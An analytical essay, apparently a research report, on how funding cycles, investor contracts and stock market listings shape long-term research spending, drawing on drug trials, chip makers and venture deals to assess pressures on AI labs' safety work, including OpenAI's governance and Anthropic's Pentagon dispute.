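Phase 1 shows how much of the drug the body can tolerate. Phase 2 adds data on side effects and helps researchers design Phase 3. Phase 3 shows whether the drug works and supplies most of the safety data, because rare side effects seldom appear in small groups. The guide calls for good data from two large controlled trials, although the FDA has long accepted one in some cases.

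Multiplying the three percentages gives a drug entering Phase 1 a 6% to 7% chance of getting through. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou use a rougher figure of one in ten in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, and they put the time from discovery to approval at about ten years.

A half-finished drug trial is worth very little. If a company with $100 million split it evenly among three drugs that each need an $80 million trial, it would end up with three unfinished trials and nothing to sell. So it pays for one trial in full and drops or postpones the other drugs, unless a larger company will pay for them in return for some of the rights. It can save a little within a trial, since the FDA gives developers wide latitude in design, but a trial with too few patients may miss a real benefit and waste all the money spent on it.

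In November 2023 Sangamo, a Californian gene therapy company, cut about 40% of its US staff and put off further spending on a treatment for Fabry disease, an inherited disorder that damages the kidneys and heart, until it could find a partner or new investors. A year later the FDA agreed to consider early approval based on a year of kidney measurements from the existing trial, so the company did not have to run another large trial. Sangamo had stopped the project for lack of money, but only the regulator could decide to accept less evidence.

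### The biotech slump after 2021

Biotech shares peaked in February 2021, and a widely traded fund that tracks them had lost more than 60% of its value by May 2022. More than 100 biotech companies listed on American stock exchanges in 2021, but only about 20 in 2022. The trade publication Fierce Biotech counted 119 rounds of layoffs in 2022, 187 in 2023 and 192 in 2024.

The worst year for jobs came later still, in 2025. Drug and biotech companies cut 16% more jobs that year than in 2024, according to *Biopharma layoffs are easing, but will it last?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Small drug companies run on cash they raised earlier, so a fall in funding can take years to cause layoffs. But Bilodeau also blames tariff threats and pressure on drug prices for the 2025 cuts, so the share price crash can't explain all of them. Between January and mid-November 2026, companies announced about 115 fewer rounds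 of cuts than in the same period of 2025.

Venture investment in biotech had rebounded by then, though mainly for companies with drugs already in trials. At least 68 companies raised more than $9.1 billion in the first half of 2026, the most for a first half since 2022 (Wu, 2026, *Biotech startup funding gap widens despite rebound in VC investment*). About 76% of the money came in rounds of $100 million or more, which left roughly $2.2 billion for all the smaller rounds. In August, Wu reported that funding had slowed for young Massachusetts companies with the "riskiest science" (2026, *Young startups miss out on biotech venture funding rebound, MassBio says*). The average first investment in a Boston start-up that had not yet begun human trials fell 40% in a year (Maddox, 2026, *‘It’s certainly not easy’*).

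Early research therefore recovered more slowly than the total did. A lab's long-term safety research is more like this early work than like a Phase 3 trial, since it is years from any product and nobody can yet show that it will succeed.

It is hard to tell from public announcements how many promising drugs companies dropped because of the slump. Companies rarely admit to dropping a good drug for lack of cash, and most drugs fail anyway.

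### Why private companies prefer quick answers

Drug companies neglect slow projects even in good years. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares cancer trials registered between 1973 and 2011. A company testing a cancer drug usually has to show that patients live longer, which takes much more time if they were likely to survive for many years anyway. A private company paid for a 3-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for early prostate cancer.

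Drug patents typically last 20 years from filing, and filing usually happens before human trials begin. If the patents on both prostate treatments had been filed when their trials started and never extended, the first treatment would have had 17 years of protected sales and the second would have had 2 years. Impatient managers or investors would put the slow project at a further disadvantage.

The registry held 11,923 trials for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, 6,083 for cancers confined to one place and 523 for prevention. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Early cancers may have fewer trials because they are harder to treat or because patients want new treatments for them less. Budish and colleagues tested these explanations in two ways.

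For leukaemias and lymphomas, the FDA often accepts a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a blood cell count that predicts survival and is available much sooner. Trials of these cancers were no rarer when patients survived longer. Among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as others, which makes it less likely that blood cancers are just easier to study.

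Budish and colleagues also compared private trials with publicly funded ones. Where survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private ones, so the private drop was about 50% larger. Budish and colleagues put the difference at 35% because they divide it by the private figure. Governments may have deliberately funded trials that companies neglected, in which case the comparison still shows a shortfall in private trials but overstates its size. Nearly all the trials that lasted more than 20 years were public.

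All six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer relied on either surrogate endpoints or public money. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of slow trials. They call the figure rough, and its dollar value could be from $7 billion to $172 billion. Some of that loss would have occurred even if companies had been perfectly patient, since faster trials help everyone.

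The research did not establish how much of the neglect of slow projects came from patents and how much from impatience. The distinction matters for AI because labs don't depend on patents as drug companies do, so the patent explanation mostly doesn't apply to them. But quick imitation by rivals also reduces the reward for slow work.

The surrogate result may be more useful. Private money went to research on slow diseases once researchers had an early measurement that regulators trusted. Alignment research has no such measurement. If researchers found one that reliably predicted whether a much stronger model would be safe, companies would have more reason to pay for the work. An unreliable one would encourage companies to improve their scores and neglect the danger, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts.

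### What drug companies do with extra cash

Krieger and colleagues studied an increase in drug companies' expected profits. In 2003 Congress created Medicare Part D, which pays for older Americans' prescription drugs. The program raised expected profits much more for companies whose drugs for older people still had many years of patent protection.

Krieger and colleagues separated the effect of cash from that of a bigger market by comparing companies that sold equally to older people and had equally long patents overall. Suppose two companies each sell one drug that makes 75% of its revenue from older patients and another that makes 50%. Company A's patent on the first drug has years left, and its patent on the second will soon expire. Company B has the reverse. Both have the same reasons to develop new drugs for older people, but A will collect more money from the drugs it already sells.

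Among 270 companies, those that gained more began developing more new drugs. Krieger and colleagues estimate an increase of 11% for a one-standard-deviation difference in exposure, but the method they use to calculate their elasticity implies closer to 30% for the average company. Nearly all the extra drugs had chemical structures unlike those of earlier candidates, and companies didn't develop more close copies of existing drugs. They also started more drugs for children and young adults, which suggests they were responding to the money as well as to demand from older patients.

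A one-standard-deviation increase in novelty cut a drug's chance of approval by 24% but raised the estimated value of its patents by about 10%. A company that fears running out of money may turn down a novel drug even when its average payoff is higher. Consistent with this, listed companies with little cash responded strongly to the windfall, while those with large reserves hardly responded. Most of the drugs that companies began developing in 2004 and 2005 drew on patent applications filed before the law passed, so the companies already had the ideas.

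Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla, in *Expected Profits and the Scientific Novelty of Innovation*, found little evidence that the same law led to scientifically new research. They asked whether anyone had used a drug's scientific approach before, while Krieger and colleagues mainly compared molecules. That difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because Krieger and colleagues also found more drugs aimed at new biological targets. Another possible reason is that Dranove and colleagues measured the response to higher demand, and a larger market may encourage safer projects than extra cash does. Extra cash may plausibly lead to more novel research, but this is less settled than either paper alone would suggest.

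If labs respond like the companies Krieger studied, a shortage of cash would push them towards small improvements to existing models and away from unusual research, including unusual safety research.

### Does the law keep safety testing alive?

The best evidence comes from what drug companies did before the law required safety testing. In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. The next year, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

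Testing that comes after a sale is also less reliable. The FDA can grant a drug accelerated approval on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, if the company promises to confirm the benefit in a later trial. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 such approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, and about a third of these were behind schedule. The companies were legally required to finish the trials, but they were already selling the drugs. Congress then gave the FDA power to require that confirmatory trials begin before approval.

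Neither example shows what happened during a funding slump. But together with the way companies cut projects after 2021, they support the claim that the law protects the safety tests on each drug that reaches the market, because a company can't earn money from the drug without them. The law doesn't protect research into side effects that no regulator has asked about, or the total amount of testing, which falls whenever companies drop projects.

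Drug companies would run some Phase 3 trials even if no law required them, because the results also show doctors and insurers that a drug works. Testing whether a model might deceive its developers does much less to help sell the model. An approval rule for AI would therefore have to compel more of the testing than drug law does, and it would depend on regulators knowing what to test.

### Booms and busts in chips

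A modern chip factory costs well over $10 billion and takes roughly two to four years to build and equip. Chip makers tend to order new factories when chips are scarce, so several may open at once after demand has cooled. Memory chips from different makers are close substitutes, and their prices can fall by more than half in a year.

Factories keep running through the glut because their owners have already paid for them. Suppose a factory costs $4 for each memory chip it makes, and each chip needs another $2 of materials, power and labour. If the price falls from $8 to $3, the maker loses $3 on each chip it sells, but it would lose $4 on each chip it didn't make. Its rivals face the same choice, so the glut lasts until demand recovers or a maker goes bankrupt, as Germany's Qimonda did in 2009 and Japan's Elpida did in 2012.

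Companies often maintain research spending through these slumps and delay factories or equipment instead. The changes below come from the companies' published accounts. Samsung's figures include its phones and other businesses.

| Company and years | Sales | Spending on plant and equipment | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2000 to 2002 | Down 21% | Down 30% | Up 4% |
| Micron, 2022 to 2023 | Down 49% | Down 36% | No change |
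| Samsung, 2022 to 2023 | Down 14% | No change | Up 14% |
| Intel, 2024 to 2025 | No change | Down by more than a quarter | Down 17% |

Micron, an American memory maker, is the clearest case of a company maintaining research spending through a downturn. In one year its sales fell by half and it lost $5.8 billion. It dismissed staff but still spent $3.1 billion on research, the same as the year before. That was only about a quarter of what it had spent on plant and equipment the previous year, so cutting equipment saved far more than cutting research would have. However, the table covers only a few large companies that survived, and those that went bankrupt might have a worse record.

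When memory prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, Intel stopped making DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, but Samsung kept investing while its parent group absorbed the losses. Prices recovered, and by the early 1990s Samsung was the largest DRAM maker. It tried the same approach in 2023, when its chip division lost about 15 trillion won (over $11 billion).

Samsung's second attempt to spend heavily through a slump went less well. Its Korean rival SK Hynix cut capital spending by more than half that year but protected high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processors in AI chips. By early 2025 SK Hynix had overtaken Samsung in DRAM sales. So a company can keep spending through a slump and still lose to one that protected the right research.

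Intel cut research when it couldn't wait for a recovery. Its trouble came mainly from falling behind rivals in manufacturing while the rest of the industry was growing. In August 2024 it announced about 15,000 job cuts, suspended its dividend and reduced its building plans. In 2025 it cancelled planned plants in Germany and Poland, slowed construction in Ohio and aimed to finish the year with about 75,000 core employees. Intel had protected research spending in 2002, but this time it fell from $16.5 billion to about $13.8 billion.

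In July 2025 Intel also warned that it might pause or abandon 14A, a future manufacturing process, unless it found a major outside customer. Dropping 14A would have saved billions of dollars and probably ended Intel's attempt to make the most advanced chips. Investors with reasons beyond a normal return then rescued the company. In August the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10%, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised, and in September Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion. Later that year Intel began making chips in volume with 18A, the process before 14A.

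### How AI labs differ from both

| | Drugs | Chips | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to revenue | About 10 years from discovery | Several years for a new process and factory | Often months after training ends |
| Fixed costs | Trials, which a company can stop between phases | Factories, paid for mostly before they make anything | Compute commitments lasting years |
| Outside approval before sale | Regulators, after trials on people | None by law for most chips, but big customers test them | None in the United States; China vets public chatbots, largely for forbidden content |
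| Who bears the harm | Patients | Mainly customers and the company's owners | Users, and people with no dealings with the lab |
| Can the owner rent out or resell the main asset? | It can sell rights to a drug, but a half-finished trial has little other use | It can make other companies' designs or sell used machines cheaply | It can often rent out spare compute quickly, if its contracts allow |

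AI labs have more room to cut testing than drug companies because they wait less time for revenue. A lab that shortens its safety tests by a month can start charging customers a month earlier, whereas a drug company that skips a trial can't sell the drug.

Large customers can also refuse products that fail their tests. Samsung's high-bandwidth memory had trouble passing Nvidia's tests in 2024, reportedly because of heat and power use, and Samsung had a strong reason to keep working on the problem although no law required it. Businesses that buy AI agents could similarly insist on tests for data leaks or unauthorised actions. But Nvidia was testing for faults that would have damaged its own products, and a lab's customers have less reason to test whether criminals could use a model against somebody else.

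Research at AI labs is more exposed to financial pressure than research at Micron because labs can easily move compute to other uses. A chip maker can save cash by postponing a factory without taking equipment from its researchers. A lab can use its researchers' chips to serve customers or rent them out, as xAI does with spare capacity. A lab would be most tempted to do this if it lost its investors while demand for compute stayed high. In a general AI slump, many labs would offer spare chips at once and rents would fall.

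## How much control do venture and strategic investors have?

A lab's managers decide whether to move chips from research to serving customers. Investors can sometimes replace those managers, block their plans or hold back money they have promised. Their power depends on the terms they negotiated when they invested and on how badly the lab needs more money.

### What venture contracts divide

An ordinary share combines a claim on profits with a vote. Venture funds usually negotiate these separately. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied the contracts for 213 investments that 14 American venture firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. The contracts had separate terms for the investors' share of the company's value, their board seats, their votes, and who gets paid first if the company closes or sells for little.

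Many of these rights depended on results. In one deal, the investors would take voting control if operating profit fell below an agreed level.

| | Company does well | Company does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' average share of the company's value | 47% | 56% |
| Deals where investors hold most votes | 53% | 69% |
| Deals where founders hold most votes | 24% | 12% |
| Deals where investors control most board seats | 25% | 36% |

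For shares and votes, the bad case also assumes that founders and staff lose any shares they haven't yet earned.

In nearly every deal, investors could recover at least what they had put in before the founders received anything. Suppose investors pay $10 billion for 10% of a lab that later sells for $20 billion. With ordinary shares they would get $2 billion. With a priority claim they would get their $10 billion back first, and in about four in ten of the deals they would also take a tenth of the rest, for a total of $11 billion. Such investors may welcome an early sale in a crisis, while founders and staff would rather keep going and hope for a recovery.

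Kaplan and Stromberg conclude that investors generally gain full control of a company that performs poorly and give up most of their control over one that performs very well. In 95% of the deals they studied, the investors' special shares turned into ordinary ones if the company went public at a high enough price, typically three times what the investors had paid.

The 14 venture capital firms in the study already had a relationship with Kaplan and Stromberg and were probably better than average. The typical funding round was $4.5 million, while frontier labs raise thousands of times more from investors who compete to invest. The study is therefore a better guide to how control shifts with a company's fortunes than to how much control a lab's investors have.

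### Biotech companies that needed a partner

Labs now raise more from strategic investors than from ordinary venture funds. The closest well-studied parallel is an alliance in which a large drug company pays a small biotech company to do research in return for rights to the results. In theory, control should go to the company whose effort matters more, which in early research is usually the small one. But a small company without cash may be unable to keep control.

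Suppose a project is worth $100 million if the small company controls it and $80 million if the large one does. The large company would receive $30 million in the first case and $50 million in the second, so it will give up control only for an upfront payment of at least $20 million. The small company would gain $40 million from keeping control and would pay the $20 million if it could, but it has no money and nobody will buy its shares. The large company therefore takes control, and the project is worth $20 million less.

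Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003), in *Do equity financing cycles matter?*, examined 200 alliances that biotech companies signed between 1980 and 1995. Alliances signed when companies were raising little money from public shareholders were more likely to give the larger partner most of the control, and they were significantly less successful. They were less likely to produce an approved drug, according to The Business of Biotechnology's *Biotech-Pharma Alliances*. Partners were also unusually likely to renegotiate them if the markets recovered.

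Weak companies may have both accepted worse terms and done worse research, so the terms themselves may not have caused the poor results. The pattern of renegotiation is some evidence that the terms did matter, since partners have less reason to rewrite an agreement that already divides control well. It isn't conclusive, because a small company with fresh cash would ask for more control anyway. *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?*, an earlier version by Lerner and Tsai (2000), links the poor results specifically to alliances that combined scarce funding with control by the larger partner, as the theory predicts.

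The timing of a deal can affect how much control an investor gets. Lerner and Merges (1998), in *Supplemental Materials for “The Control of Technology Alliances”*, describe ALZA, a drug delivery company that in January 1978 had about two weeks' cash left, was breaking its loan terms and couldn't sell shares to the public. The Swiss drug maker Ciba-Geigy rescued it and took eight of its eleven board seats, 80% of the votes and the power to block other alliances. But ALZA's researchers often ignored Ciba-Geigy's instructions or went around its managers, and in 1981 Ciba-Geigy gave up and sold its shares back.

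In 1991 ImmuLogic, an allergy drug company, feared that a partner would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic ran out of money. So it went public first, then signed an alliance seven months later and kept an equal say in American marketing. Lerner and Merges studied a wider set of alliances and counted how many of 25 control rights each company gave up, such as the right to manage trials or to shelve a project. Companies with more revenue and cash gave up fewer of these rights.

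### What cloud companies obtained from AI labs

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered five companies to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the terms of these partnerships, with many details blacked out.

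| Term | What FTC staff found | How it could affect a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Profit claims | All three cloud companies had shares in the lab or rights to its profits, and several deals also shared revenue | The partner earns more when the lab sells more |
| Advice and notice | At least one partner could advise the lab's leaders, and at least one heard of important decisions in advance | The partner can object before a launch or a delay |
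| Equal access | At least one lab could not release a model itself before putting it on its partner's cloud | The lab finds it harder to try a model on its own customers first |
| Cloud spending | Labs had to spend much of the investment on the partner's cloud | The lab can't use that money for salaries |
| Technology | Several deals gave the partner access to models, methods or source code | The partner could continue the work without the lab |

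The staff described no terms that set how much compute a lab must use for customers or for safety. Labs could spend the cloud money on training, inference or storage, and some partners gave much larger discounts than they advertised, which made every kind of research cheaper. An investor can therefore decide where a lab buys its compute without deciding how the lab uses it.

The spending terms also protect the investor. Google had reportedly invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. According to one cloud company's documents, if its partner lab ran out of money, the company could resell the capacity or use it itself. An investor with so little to lose can more easily refuse to help a lab in trouble, although in 2026 the sums were far larger and a general AI slump would make spare capacity hard to resell.

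The staff cautioned that partners had used their rights to different degrees, and the companies' documents ended in September 2024. By then Microsoft had given up its observer seat on OpenAI's board, while regulators were examining the partnership.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and no board member represented investors. Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion, had no vote and learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

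Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. On 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and stating that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

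Microsoft's offer was credible because of its contract with OpenAI. FTC staff quote Nadella as saying "we have everything" that month, meaning that Microsoft had the rights, people, computers and data to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. OpenAI's staff could also leave easily. About 70% of the venture deals that Kaplan and Stromberg studied temporarily barred founders from joining a competitor, but California courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses.

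Many employees also had a financial reason to sign. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times OpenAI's value early that year. If the company had collapsed, those shares might have become worthless. But many signatories were loyal to Altman or angry that the board had explained so little, and it's unclear from the letter how much the money mattered.

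There is little evidence that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman over safety, though the episode is sometimes described as investors defeating a board that wanted more safety. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Investors with no votes did, however, help defeat a board that had every formal power it needed. A board trying to slow a model's release against the wishes of staff and the main supplier of compute would face the same problem.

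### OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

OpenAI's investors originally held claims to a limited amount of profit. FTC staff put Microsoft's limit at a reported $92 billion. Investors wanted ordinary shares without a limit, and made some of their funding conditional on getting them. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if the company didn't convert within two years. SoftBank's March 2025 agreement provided up to $40 billion, but that could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

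OpenAI's first restructuring plan, from December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the plan, notes that the nonprofit would have become a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could object. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is all of humanity. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025, and both offices accepted a revised one in October.

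Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what OpenAI agreed to in return:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and can stop a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
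- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and can attend all of the company's board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the company's board.

Investors received ordinary shares two months before SoftBank's deadline, but the nonprofit kept the control that the first plan would have removed. The deadline probably also helped the attorneys general, since a lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring past December and cost OpenAI up to $20 billion.

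The value of the nonprofit's control is disputed. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board did try to use its power in November 2023, but lost. The new conditions would make a similar attempt easier to defend in court, but they can't stop staff from leaving. The rule requiring two independent directors also allows the two boards to overlap almost completely.

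The conditions restrict OpenAI's releases more than how it allocates resources. Delaware's list sets no minimum for safety staff or compute. OpenAI's directors could treat moving chips from long-term safety research to paying customers as an ordinary business decision, in which they may consider shareholders' interests. A funding squeeze would affect that kind of decision.

### Amazon's conditions

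A strategic investor can hold back part of its money, as Amazon did with its $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Amazon announced that it would pay $15 billion first and the other $35 billion, 70% of the total, "when certain conditions are met". Investors held back part of the money in this way in about 15% of the deals in Kaplan and Stromberg's study.

The conditions are not public. GeekWire reported that Amazon redacted from its filing both the milestone that would oblige it to pay the $35 billion on five business days' notice and the events that would end that obligation. Tom's Hardware, citing sources who spoke to *The Information*, reported that OpenAI might have to complete an IPO or reach an undefined milestone towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.

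The IPO condition would reward growing sales and orderly accounts, while the AGI condition would reward capabilities research. Neither rewards safety work directly, although a serious accident could delay an IPO. If the reports are right, a delay to OpenAI's listing, now planned for 2027, could leave it without $35 billion, more than a quarter of the cash it held in late 2026. But the conditions may have changed since February, and Amazon has its own reasons to pay. OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips and spend another $100 billion on its cloud, which it could hardly do if it ran out of money.

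### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Defense Department insisted that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. At the end of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could force military contractors to stop using Claude.

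The contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mathews (2026), *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Investors feared the label much more than losing the contract, because businesses provided about 80% of the company's revenue and many of them also work for the government.

Investors pressed Anthropic, mostly to settle its dispute with the Pentagon. Seven people who knew of the talks told Reuters (*Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*, 2026) that investors had repeated their support while asking the company to find a solution, and that some complained its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had antagonised officials. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and other investors, and some backers approached people they knew in the Trump administration. Several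 thought Amodei couldn't be seen to give in, because he would alienate staff and the customers who had flocked to Claude over his stand.

The six investors Mathews interviewed disagreed about Anthropic's position. One rejected it outright. Another respected it but said America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with fewer limits. Others backed the company, and one thought the publicity would bring in more than the lost contracts cost. Mathews notes that the largest investors will carry more weight than the roughly 270 other shareholders.

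Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, declined to take Anthropic's side when its dispute with the Pentagon came up in a private meeting with Hegseth, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*. This doesn't prove disloyalty, since one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked its backers to say nothing. A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia did write to Hegseth in early March to object to the kind of label at issue in the dispute, without naming Anthropic. But Amazon also sells to the government, and a strategic investor with a large customer to protect may stay out of a fight that a venture fund would join.

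In the first week of March, Anthropic still had both bans in place. The dispute didn't cut off its funding either. Investors had valued it at $380 billion shortly before, and by mid-year it was worth about $965 billion, although fast-growing sales explain much of that rise. The case is encouraging for safeguards that customers and staff can see and value, but it is little evidence about long-term safety research, which an investor could question in a private meeting without any public reaction.

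### Why labs may have the upper hand

Investors arguably had little control over the leading labs in 2026. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. They also compete with each other to sell cloud services, so neither could easily threaten to cut Anthropic off. FTC staff found that Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI has since signed large contracts with several of Microsoft's rivals.

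Suppliers also depend on the labs. Anthropic was the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips when it fell out with the Pentagon, so driving it away would have hurt Amazon's chip business as well as its shares. A lab with a well-known partner may also find it easier to raise money elsewhere. Nicholson, Danzon and McCullough found in *Biotech-Pharmaceutical Alliances as a Signal of Asset and Firm Quality* that biotech companies received much higher valuations from venture and public investors after their first alliance. They attribute this to the signal an alliance sends about quality.

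A lab's clearest advantage over investors is demand for its shares. When more investors want to buy than the lab needs, it can turn away anyone who asks for a board seat or a say over research. An investor who disliked Anthropic's spending on safety in 2026 could sell to somebody who didn't mind it.

This argument is convincing for Anthropic in 2026 but weaker for OpenAI. Investors pushed OpenAI into a restructuring, and by December it was struggling to raise $20 billion at a lower valuation than it had sought. The argument also relies on several investors being willing to invest at the same time. ALZA had to accept Ciba-Geigy's terms because it had two weeks' cash and no alternative. OpenAI had years of cash, so it could reject bad terms for a good while. If it did begin to lose control, the first sign would probably be the terms of a new funding round, such as board seats, priority claims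 or a return to a single cloud provider.

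## Does a stock market listing change what a lab works on?

A stock market listing at a high enough price usually ends the special rights that venture investors negotiate. After that, a shareholder who dislikes a company's research plans can usually do little except sell. Managers are instead under pressure to keep the share price up and meet analysts' forecasts. Research makes those forecasts harder to meet because it reduces profit now and pays off years later, if at all.

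### Companies that listed and companies that nearly did

Comparing a company's research before and after its listing can be misleading. Companies often list soon after a breakthrough, so their research would probably look worse over the next few years even if they had stayed private. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) instead compares American companies that went public with ones that filed to do so but withdrew.

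Weak companies may be more likely to withdraw, so Bernstein also used movements in the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy share index. Companies often withdraw if the index falls in the two months after they file, and such a short fall shouldn't otherwise affect their research years later. Suppose two similar software companies file in the same year, one just before the market rises and the other just before it falls. If only the first lists and their patents then diverge, the listing is the most likely reason. Bernstein also checked two-month market movements outside the filing period and found no effect on later patents.

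Andrews (2013), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes a study of nearly 2,000 companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003 and nearly 40,000 patents. Over the five years after listing, companies produced as many patents as before, but other inventors cited them about 40% less. Inventors at newly listed companies were about 18% more likely to leave, and the patent quality of those who stayed fell by 48%. The companies also hired new inventors and bought other firms. Within five years, almost a third of their patents came from these purchases, and those patents were better than the ones they produced themselves.

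A similar change at an AI lab could be hard to see. The lab might publish as many safety papers as before while its researchers chose more conventional problems, and some of the people with the most original ideas might leave to start their own companies.

It's less clear why research changes. Managers of a listed company may avoid risky projects because a public failure could cost them their jobs. Private companies may also have been pursuing too many long shots, or the new money may have let listed ones concentrate on selling what they had already invented. Andrews reports that the decline was much larger at companies where the chief executive didn't also chair the board, which usually leaves the chief executive less protected from investors. This supports the first explanation. Anthropic also splits the two jobs, but between Dario Amodei and his sister and co-founder Daniela, so the split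 gives outside shareholders little extra influence.

Bernstein's estimate best describes companies that would have withdrawn their listings in a bad market. Anthropic probably wasn't one of them, since it listed on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). It is also far larger than the companies in the study, and patents are an imperfect measure of AI research. The 40% figure is therefore a poor forecast for a lab, but the direction of the change may still apply. *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015), a summary of a marketing study, similarly reports that newly listed companies introduced more innovations, but less groundbreaking ones.

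### What managers give up to meet a forecast

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. About 80% of those surveyed said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% would delay a new project even if this cost the company some value. According to Duke's Fuqua School of Business, the researchers were surprised that finance chiefs said they changed real spending instead of adjusting the accounts. But few executives would have wanted to admit to adjusting the accounts so soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

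Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, looked for cuts to research spending made to meet profit forecasts, using the accounts of about 1,500 American companies from 1990 to 2018. Profits were just above analysts' forecasts much more often than just below them. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at companies that just met the forecast than at those that just missed it, while spending on buildings and equipment did not clearly differ.

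Accounting rules may explain why managers choose to cut research. A company subtracts research spending from its profit immediately but spreads the cost of equipment over several years. Cutting $100 million of research raises this year's profit by $100 million before tax, while cutting $100 million of chips that would have lasted five years raises it by about $20 million. But a lab that rents its chips increases its profit by cancelling an experiment only if it can stop paying for the chips or use them to serve customers.

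The cuts seem to have been real, since the number of new patents grew 23 points more slowly over the next four years at companies that had just met the forecast. Managers had a reason to cut, because senior executives whose companies just missed were paid about 3.6% less and were more likely to leave. But Terry warns that the comparison doesn't show that meeting a target causes cuts, because healthy companies can cut more easily and so are more likely to just meet the forecast. The same doubt applies to the higher injury rates at firms that just met their forecasts.

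Shore (2023), in *Living up to Analyst Expectations*, found that managers can meet analysts' forecasts without cutting research. Shore studied mergers of stockbroking firms, which change the set of analysts who follow a company for reasons unrelated to the company. Companies' reported earnings moved one-for-one with the forecasts, mainly through accruals, which are judgements about when to count revenue and costs. Managers may adjust the accounts first and cut research only when that isn't enough.

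Terry's explanation of why boards tolerate this pressure matters for safety. In his model, managers want more research than is good for the owners, because it brings prestige and a bigger company to run. A manager therefore treats each dollar of research as costing

1 − private benefit + penalty for missing the target × rise in the chance of missing it

Terry estimates the private benefit at about 9 cents, so without a penalty a manager would fund a project that cost $1 and returned only 92 cents. The penalty offsets some of this bias, and in the model it makes the average company worth about 1% more. But other companies would also have learned from the research that the penalty prevents. Terry calculates that the pressure slows American growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and leaves the public about 1% worse off.

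Long-term safety research benefits people outside the company even more than ordinary research does, so pressure that benefits shareholders could cut work the public badly needs. The argument is weaker for capabilities research. If faster progress at one lab pushes its rivals to take more risks, the public might gain from some of the cuts Terry counts as a loss.

### Do listed companies invest less?

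*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries from 2001 to 2011, using more than 400,000 yearly records of private firms. Private companies invested substantially more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to changes in investment opportunities.

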